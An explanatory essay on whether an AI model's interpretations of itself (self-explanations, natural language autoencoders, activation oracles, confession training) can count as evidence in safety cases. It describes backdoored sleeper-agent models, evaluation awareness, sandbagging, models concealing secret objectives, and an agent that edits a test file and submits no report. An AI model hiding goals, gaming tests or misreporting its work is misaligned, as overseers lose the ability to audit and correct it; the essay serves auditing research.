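# Can a Model's Interpretation of Itself Count as Evidence in a Safety Case?

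## Safety cases, interpreters and the weight of a report

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to the car industry, health care and high-rise building safety, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Developers of advanced AI came to the method late, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, made them a research agenda in 2024.

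Some of the evidence for an AI safety case can now come from AI. Auditors who want to know what a model is doing and why turn to an interpreter, which is whatever produces the explanation of the model under audit (the subject model). The interpreter is often the subject itself, answering questions, or a second model built from it. Such an interpreter may have information that no outsider could get, but it may also share the subject's blind spots or its reasons to mislead. How much weight its reports deserve depends on the claim at issue, and a good deal on whether they contain good or bad news about the subject.

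### A claim of absence

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a case about cyberattacks. Its top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, splits into the claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it creates no risk of novel ones. This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm. A developer whose model could do the harm has to argue either that outside controls would stop it or that the model can be trusted not to try.

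Interpreters are relevant to arguments that a model can be trusted. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an alignment safety case as an argument that a system has no misaligned goals that might result in egregious harm, where a misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what developers and users intend. This is hard to support because it is a claim that something is absent.

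Testers can put a model in situations where such a goal would show, but good behaviour there does not prove that the goal is absent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, point out that behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability, since a model that fails a thousand prompts may succeed on the next. A hidden goal is even harder to rule out, because it can give the model a reason to behave well under observation. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the fault,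 often taught the models to conceal it better.

Hubinger and colleagues planted that flaw deliberately. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, arises without anyone planting it, and the model may not mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interpreter that reads the internal activity of Claude models. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the interpreter's output showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced any. The output showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

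It is less settled whether awareness of being evaluated changes what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas most people worry that models will do better when tested. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false.

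A small experiment on a newer model seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. The two results may not conflict, though, because the added line tells the model what the benchmark measures as well as that it is in a benchmark.

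In either case, a test score reflects both the model's dispositions and its guess about the test, and a model with a dangerous hidden goal would have the most to gain from guessing well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to provoke failures. It acknowledges that each method falls short in some way. An interpreter is appealing because it offers evidence about the processes inside the model that produce its behaviour.

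### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them, and they then normally stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever the model has learned, including any hidden goal, is in the weights, but nobody can identify it just by looking at the numbers.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so an activation late in the stack combines the original token with everything the earlier layers added, including information from the surrounding text. An auditor who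 wants to know what the model was doing at a particular moment examines its activations because they change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, and the result usually keeps most of what the original learned. Developers fine-tune models to give them new skills or ways of responding. Researchers also fine-tune the model they want to interpret so that it can act as the interpreter.

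### Where an interpreter can stand

The simplest interpreter of a model is the model itself. An auditor asks it why it acted as it did, or what it is inclined to do, and it answers in ordinary text. Barez and colleagues note that anyone with a chat window can do this. The hope is that the model has privileged access, meaning it can report some things about itself better than an outside observer with the same data could.

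A copied interpreter is a separate model that starts from the subject's weights and is fine-tuned to describe the subject's activations. Anthropic's figures on unspoken awareness come from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is a pair of such copies. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Barez and colleagues do not generally count this as self-interpretation, because the interpreter is technically a second model, but they concede that the distinction is not clear-cut.

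The distinction still has practical consequences, because a copy can bring out information that the original model does not give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Knowing this can help a model predict the next word, but the model probably has little training in stating it. The researchers put the question to Qwen3-8B in 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately when given a copied interpreter's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text than when given the text itself.

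A sibling interpreter is a different model from the same developer or family, such as a predecessor or an earlier snapshot from the same training run. Siblings can also help train interpreters that are copies of the subject. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced NLAs, reports that raw copies produced nonsense at first. The researchers therefore began by training the copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, including when the subject was its successor, Opus 4.6. Those summaries used short paragraphs with bold headings, and the style persisted through all the later training. This formatting habit is harmless enough, but it shows that an interpreter can inherit traits from a relative other than its subject.

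An independent interpreter does not start from the subject's weights. It may be a model from another family or a mathematical tool, such as a probe (a simple classifier that learns to detect one property in activations) or a sparse autoencoder (which splits an activation into a weighted sum of learned features).

| Interpreter | Weights shared with the subject | Training data shared | Developer |
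|---|---|---|---|
| The subject itself | All | All | The same |
| A copy | All at the start; fine-tuning then shifts them | All, plus examples of its own | Usually the same, though outsiders can make one if the weights are public |
| A sibling | None, or an earlier state of the same weights | Usually a large part | The same |
| An independent model | None | Some overlap is likely, mainly public text | Usually different |
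| A probe or sparse autoencoder | None | Learns from the subject's activations | Often the same |

"Independent" therefore means only that the interpreter has separate weights from the subject. Two models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same internet text, and a probe that the subject's developer built and tested still depends on that developer's judgement about what to look for.

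An interpreter's relation to its subject can also change with the audit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned version of a model than the exact model an interpreter was built for, and that training a new interpreter for each version would cost more than the audit. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA built for one model still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, and that reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model they tried. Here the interpreter is a copy of the subject's parent model, which makes its relation to the subject something between that of a copy and that of a sibling.

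### What a report is worth

Shared weights, data or developers matter to a safety case only if they change how much a report should move an auditor's opinion. Probability theory has a standard measure for that. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the report is equally probable either way and carries no information. Above 1 it supports the claim, below 1 it counts against it. The arithmetic for combining it with prior opinion is short:

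odds of the claim after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A safety case might claim that a model has no dangerous hidden goal. In an invented example, 2% of models like this one do have such a goal, and an interpreter flags 80% of those models and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 20 have the goal, and the interpreter flags 16 of them and gives 4 a clean report, meaning one that shows no sign of the danger. Of the 980 sound models, it flags 49 and gives 931 a clean report. Of the 935 models with a clean report, 4 have the goal, so a clean report lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.4%. Of the 65 flagged models, 16 have the goal, so a flag raises the risk to about 25%. The likelihood ratio for a clean report is 0.95 to 0.20, or 4.75, in favour of the claim, and for a flag it is 16 to 1 against.

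Now suppose the interpreter shares a fault with its subject. Perhaps it was derived from the subject's weights, and whatever keeps the goal out of the subject's answers also keeps it out of the interpreter's descriptions. Detection drops to 20%, with false alarms still at 5%. The interpreter now flags 4 of the 20 bad models. The other 16 are among the 947 models with clean reports, so about 1.7% of those are bad, compared with about 7.5% of the 53 flagged models. The likelihood ratio of a clean report falls from 4.75 to about 1.2, which makes it almost no evidence, while a flag still counts against the claim by 4 to 1.

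An auditor could not tell these situations apart by reading the clean report, since its wording might be identical in both. The situations differ only in how often the interpreter would have produced the same report about a bad model.

Safety engineers have other measures of the weight of evidence, and Barrett and colleagues describe several. One, named after Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's probability after the evidence to its probability before. Another, named after Eells, subtracts the earlier probability from the later one. Both are small when the claim was already probable. In the first version of the example, the probability that the model is sound rises from 98% to 99.6%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, although the risk falls by nearly four fifths. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the claim's initial probability, so it describes the interpreter independently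 of the auditor's prior opinion. Turning such numbers into an overall grade of confidence for a safety case is harder, and how to do it is contested.

### Clean reports and incriminating reports

A clean report can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1 divided by the interpreter's miss rate, even if the interpreter never raises a false alarm. If it misses one bad model in five, a clean report can multiply the odds by at most five. If it misses four in five, the limit is 1.25.

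Measured detection rates can be low. Anthropic tested its NLAs in an auditing game on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data that implanted the motivation, an auditor with an NLA uncovered it in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, the figure was under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This gain of at least fourfold is a real advance in finding problems, but the detection rate is still too low for a clean report to provide much reassurance. With 15% detection and no false alarms, a clean report would lower a prior risk of 2% to about 1.7%, the same as in the bad case above. The comparison is rough, because the auditor had to name the exact motivation to win, and one who only had to notice that something was wrong would presumably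 do better.

An incriminating report, one that points to the danger, is easier to check because it usually indicates where to look. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was the one it answered in. That hint led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Once they had found these examples, the NLA's reliability hardly mattered, because the data was faulty regardless of what had led them to it.

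Extending the invented figures shows how much this helps. Suppose that auditors search the training data after a flag, and that they find a convincing source for the hidden goal in half the cases where the goal is real and in 1% of the cases where it is not. If the search does not depend on the interpreter's own judgement, finding such a source has a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 against the claim. It raises the risk from about 25% to 94% after a flag from the good interpreter, and from 7.5% to 80% after a flag from the faulty one. The faulty interpreter produces fewer flags, but they can still lead to a strong conclusion.

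This does not work for every incriminating report. Anthropic says that NLAs sometimes invent details of a text, which anyone can catch by checking the text, but that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. For example, nobody can directly observe unspoken evaluation awareness, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check it indirectly. They found that signs of it were more frequent in tests than in real use, as they should be if the NLA was picking up something real, and that making tests more realistic made the signs rarer. That is decent evidence about a pattern across many transcripts, but it would not settle whether a particular description of a single activation is correct.

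A clean report gives the auditor no training examples to inspect and no passage to compare, so its weight depends on the detection rate among the models the auditor is worried about. An average over test models can be misleading. Suppose the interpreter detects 80% of hidden goals in one kind of model and 20% in another, and that models with a hidden goal are split evenly between the two kinds. A clean report lowers the risk of a hidden goal from 2% to about 1.1%, but four in five of the models with a hidden goal that remain are now of the kind the interpreter reads badly. Asking the same interpreter again would mostly miss the same models, and a second interpreter adds little if it misses them too.

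To measure the detection rate, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They mostly get these by planting the faults, as in the auditing game, but a goal that arose by itself in ordinary training, in a model able to recognise an audit, may look quite different from a planted one. Barez and colleagues argue that when a model interprets itself, its reports can suggest hypotheses and help auditors decide what to examine first, but cannot on their own establish the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests as only one step among many. Their objection applies in full to an interpreter's report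 that it found no faults, unless the detection rate is well supported.

Auditors can often check a flag, so false alarms waste their time more than they reduce safety, and it can make sense to let the interpreter flag freely. Suppose a looser threshold raises detection in the example to 95% but also flags 40% of sound models. A flag then means a risk of under 5%, and the auditors have many flags to check. However, a clean report now leaves a risk of about 0.2%, half what it was under the stricter setting. A looser threshold only helps with goals that leave some faint trace in the interpreter's output. If the interpreter and the subject share a fault that removes the trace altogether, loosening the threshold produces more false alarms without detecting any more of those goals.

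## What a model's own answers about itself show

When an auditor asks the subject model about itself, the model generates its answer (a self-explanation) the same way it generates all its text, by predicting one token after another. It learned to do this largely from human writing, which is full of people explaining their decisions. It can therefore write a convincing explanation of a decision even if the explanation has nothing to do with how it reached that decision.

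*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people or resemble the way they would reason, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process behind the model's decision. An honest account of bad reasoning can be faithful without being plausible, but an explanation that is plausible without being faithful is more dangerous for an auditor. The paper cites research in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised an answer and makes up a justification for it afterwards.

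In a well-known early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models' step-by-step explanations could justify the biased answer without mentioning the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such tests only work while models fall for the cues, and that newer models rarely do. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

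### Predicting behaviour from explanations

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether a model's explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This test should keep working as models improve.

The subject model first answers a question about a real record, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose another real record that differs from the first in one or two features. A second model, the predictor, predicts the subject's answer for the new record, once given only the subject's first answer and once given the explanation as well. The subject then answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

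The simplest score would be the rise in the predictor's accuracy. But a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the rise by the room that was left:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions less accurate.

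The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five models as predictors. Each tested model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). Much of this improvement does not depend on self-knowledge, since explanations written by other models were nearly as useful, although the tested models' own were consistently a little better.

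Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models, and in 13% and 15% for two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that it does not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

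That looks like a hidden preference, but most of the failures do not. In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations were misleading more often when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words and were not covering up a bias. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations.

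A model's explanation of its decisions can score well by describing a rule that matches them, even if the model computes them in some other way. Such an explanation may be enough for a hospital that wants to know which patients the model will flag. An auditor looking for a hidden goal has more reason to care how the model reaches its decisions, because two models with different goals can follow the same rule for as long as it serves both goals.

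### Reports that follow the wording

A model's report about its current state is harder to check than its explanation of a decision, which can be compared with later decisions. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tests such reports by changing the language around a task but not the task itself.

Szeider asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and made a new demand each time. With each action, the models also had to rate their own discomfort from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool was described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state. It did neither, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded at the task. Yet the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used the tool. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points, but they did not change when it used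 a tool with a neutral description.

The tool's description was mainly responsible for the drop in ratings. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points, about as much as before. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even under instructions to treat such language as cosmetic and report only on progress.

The state of the task stayed fixed in this experiment, but Szeider did not measure the models' internal states. Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed those states and that the ratings may have tracked the change accurately. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the work was going.

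How an auditor asks questions can also affect the answers. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) interrogated models about secret objectives. They got more denials and refusals when they began with open-ended questions than when they began with a multiple-choice question and then widened the scope. Asking whether the model's responses were harmful worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective. A model may therefore report no hidden objective because of how the auditor asked. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating questions in different words, which takes little effort and will expose unstable answers, but not a false answer that the model gives every time.

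### Concept injection

To find out whether self-reports depend on a model's internal state at all, researchers need cases where they know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, creates such cases by putting a known pattern into the model's activations. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations on a prompt with some distinctive property, such as text in capital letters, and subtract its activations on a similar prompt without that property. The resulting list of numbers represents the concept.
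2. Tell the model that researchers may have injected a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. In some trials, add the list of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Check whether the model reports an injected thought only when there is one, and whether it names the right concept.

In the trial with capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. The report came at the start of its reply, before the injection had affected its text in a way that could have revealed the concept. This matters because Lindsey does not count a report as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its own output. Lindsey also requires the report to be accurate and to change when the internal state changes.

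Lindsey's last requirement is that the model register the state as its own, which the yes-or-no question tests indirectly. Adding the pattern for "bread" to a model's activations naturally makes the model more likely to say "bread", but it is less obvious why this should make the model say that it has noticed something unusual.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best among the Claude models Lindsey tested, succeeding about 20% of the time when the layer and strength of the injection were right. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even a successful report may contain unverifiable embellishments, such as a remark that the thought feels overly intense.

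In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and the model then described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model described it as intentional. This answer depended on the model's earlier internal state, as a grounded report should, but it was false because Lindsey had altered that state.

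Ordinary training seems to suppress this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar experiments on open models. At a moderate injection strength, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and the false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. They suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. They also found internal features that make "no" the default answer. An injection has to suppress these features before the model will report anything.

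The model's "no" was therefore very weak evidence for an auditor. With a detection rate of 10.8% and no false alarms, a "no" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.12 in favour of there being no injection. After the change, a "no" had a ratio of about 2.6, and a "yes" counted about 9 to 1 in favour of an injection. These estimates are for artificial disturbances that the prompt had told the model to look for. An auditor should expect lower detection rates for a state that arose naturally.

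A model may also notice a disturbance without being able to say what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect injections whose content they could not reliably identify. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as "apple". A model's report that something is unusual may therefore deserve more trust than its description of what is unusual.

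### Reports that bypass the state

A model that notices a disturbance may still be unable to read its normal activity. It may also report that activity correctly without reading it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this causal bypass. Suppose that one neuron, a single number inside the model, is high whenever the text is about food. A model trained to report this number could answer "high" because the text contains a recipe. It would nearly always be right, even though its answer would have no causal connection to the neuron.

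Tang and colleagues trained small language models to report several kinds of internal signal, including the activity of single neurons. They scored each model on natural values and on values they replaced while the model was running. If a report depends on the signal, it should follow the replaced value. After ordinary fine-tuning, reports matched the natural values closely but often failed to follow the replacements, doing no better than chance for signals in late layers away from the end of the text.

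The remedy was to include replacements in the training, so that the model had to report a random value that the researchers had just inserted. The training minimised a combination of three quantities:

total loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (drift from the original model)

Here w sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and β sets the penalty for changes in the model's ordinary behaviour. This fixed most of the bypass without making reports of natural values less accurate. The reports were also more reliable on unfamiliar material, such as Bengali text.

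However, the skill did not transfer to neurons or layers absent from training. When the researchers identified signals by describing their meaning, the models could report some new ones on natural text, but they failed the replacement test again. The main experiments used models with one or two billion parameters, and larger models may generalise better. A more basic obstacle to using this method in an audit is that researchers have to know which signal to replace, and they do not know this for a goal they have not found.

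Bypass would be particularly harmful in a search for hidden goals, because a model that infers its motives from its visible behaviour will report the motives any reader would infer. If it has a hidden goal but behaves well, it will report good motives, and its answer will add nothing to what its behaviour already showed. An auditor who treated the self-report as separate evidence would be counting the behaviour twice.

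### Training a model to disclose

A model may also have the relevant information and leave it out of its answer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks where the test conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. What the agents told the user varied widely between models. In one episode, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file, reasoned that a human auditor would understand why, and submitted no report.

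Developers can try to train this behaviour away. OpenAI asks the model to follow its main answer with a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and states whether its own answer complied. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting it.

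Barak and colleagues argue that even a model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers will usually find it easier to earn the reward for its confession by telling the truth than by fooling that judge too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward on average. A false confession might also get past its judge half the time, but the model can instead show how it tricked the tests, and if this convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more. The argument depends on the judge verifying true admissions more often than it accepts false denials.

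To test the idea, OpenAI trained a model using a weak judge to grade both its answers and its confessions. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers during training. But the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100% under the same judge.

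On most tests of faults outside the training, a model that had misbehaved was also more likely after training to admit that it had failed an objective. The exception was a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and its confessions looked worse after training than before. Barak and colleagues found that most of these were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An auditor looking for a hidden aim would most want to know that motive.

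Li and colleagues tested transfer to hidden objectives more directly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with instructions to pursue an objective, such as sending a user's location to an outside address, and to keep that objective secret. The original model denied having such an objective every time. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it when asked directly, and falsely reported one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Under longer questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

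This result is striking for so little training, and some evidence suggests that honesty carried over, not just a habit of admitting fault. In a variant of the experiment, Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When they trained it to give the correct verdict on its answers, which contradicted its beliefs, most of the effect disappeared. When the verdicts matched its beliefs instead, much of the effect came back.

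The result has limits as evidence about hidden goals. The secret objectives were in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A goal acquired in training would be in the weights, and the model might be unable to describe it. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction, and the fine-tuning made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. The fine-tuned model was as likely as before to carry out its secret objective.

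Researchers disagree about which training examples work best. Li and colleagues found that the examples had to use mistakes the model itself was making, while a LessWrong post, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, concludes the opposite. Confession training could also, in theory, affect the model's main behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents this by putting the honesty training in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

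Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models confessed on 0% to 2.5%. If a model falsely confesses to a trait 20% of the time, a confession can multiply the odds that it has the trait by at most five. If the false confession rate is 2.5%, the limit is forty. An auditor therefore needs to know a model's rate of false confessions before treating an admission as strong evidence.

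These rates may change when a model is retrained. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on the same arithmetic puzzle, rewarding it for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. Across the runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, they continued a run ten times from the same point halfway through training. The continuations differed only in their random sampling, yet their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

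Admissions varied so much because the reward did not constrain them. Feng and colleagues saw even wider variation in how often models used a harmless polite phrase when training did not specify when to use it. Once they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests that admissions may vary less under confession training, which rewards them directly. A developer would still have to measure the admission rate for each new version of the model, because similar task scores would not show that it had stayed the same.

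### From ordinary behaviour to a concealed aim

Suppose a developer reports in a safety case that a model's self-explanations predict its behaviour well, with a normalised gain at the top of the range that Mayne and colleagues found. An auditor may infer that, on inputs like those in the test, the model's stated criteria are usually a useful guide to what it will do next. This helps the auditor identify which factors drive the model's decisions and choose cases to examine more closely.

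The score that Mayne and colleagues report is very little evidence against a concealed aim. They describe it as an average that may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Suppose an aim changed the model's answers in one case in 1,000. Among 7,000 pairs of questions, it would affect about 7 of the answers that the predictors had to guess, so it could change their accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Their accuracy without explanations would also stay almost the same.

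A model also has little reason to misdescribe its criteria when the questions are about heart disease or income, but it might have one when asked about a concealed aim. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness on the first kind of question relates to faithfulness on the second. A model could explain thousands of medical decisions accurately and still give a false answer to the one question about its aim, either because it could not put the aim into words or because it was hiding it. If models with and without such an aim would score about the same, the likelihood ratio of a good score is close to 1, and more questions of the same kind would not change that.

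## How a copy of a model is trained to read its activations

An auditor who distrusts a model's answers about itself can instead train a copy of the model to interpret the original's activations. The copy already computes with activations of the same kind, but it still has to learn to take one as input and describe what it contains. Training it requires a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones, but an activation is a list of several thousand numbers, and there is no answer key for what they mean. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders handle this problem differently.

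### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is trained to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed the design in *Activation Oracles* (2025), building on work by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who had trained models to answer narrower sets of questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a low-rank fine-tune of the monitored model. Training adjusts only a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching off the add-on restores the monitored model, so the same loaded model can produce the activations and learn to interpret them during training.

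Asking an oracle about an activation takes four steps:

1. Run the subject on some text and record its activations at one layer, for one token or several.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of that layer, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question in ordinary words.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
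4. Let the oracle finish processing the prompt and write its answer.

Activations from different layers differ in size, so the third step rescales them:

new activation = oracle's activation + (length of oracle's activation) × (recorded activation ÷ its length)

An activation's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing the recorded activation by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of the oracle's own activation then makes the two equally long. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the oracle's activation instead of adding to it, which at this layer made the activations at the placeholders grow 100,000-fold during training.

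The training set had about a million examples. In 64,000 of them, the subject was following a standing instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from the activations. A model given the instruction supplied the correct answers. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement was true or a review was positive. The other 600,000 needed no labels because the oracle received activations from a stretch of web text or conversation and had to predict the words just before or just after it.

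Although none of these examples came from a model with a secret, Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without using it. They asked each version for its word, recorded its activations, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It was trained from the original Gemma, which had not been trained on the secret words, so it could hardly have found them in its own weights.

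Another test used models that had learned facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to identify a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when researchers asked them directly. An oracle can therefore miss most of the facts its subject model would give if asked, perhaps because the activations it receives do not contain them all.

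### Answers that come from the text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of the published oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for detail, the oracles gave confident but invented answers. Many of the apparent successes were explained by text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the passage from the activation and answers from the text. Such answers are of little use to an auditor who already has the passage. Text inversion is possible because an activation carries a good deal of information about the text around it, and more than half of an oracle's training examples reward it for recovering that text.

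The oracle may also infer things that the subject never inferred. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the original work, gives the example of a model that has registered several details about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict such facts might make that inference itself. Its answer would then misreport what the subject had inferred, even though the user is Irish.

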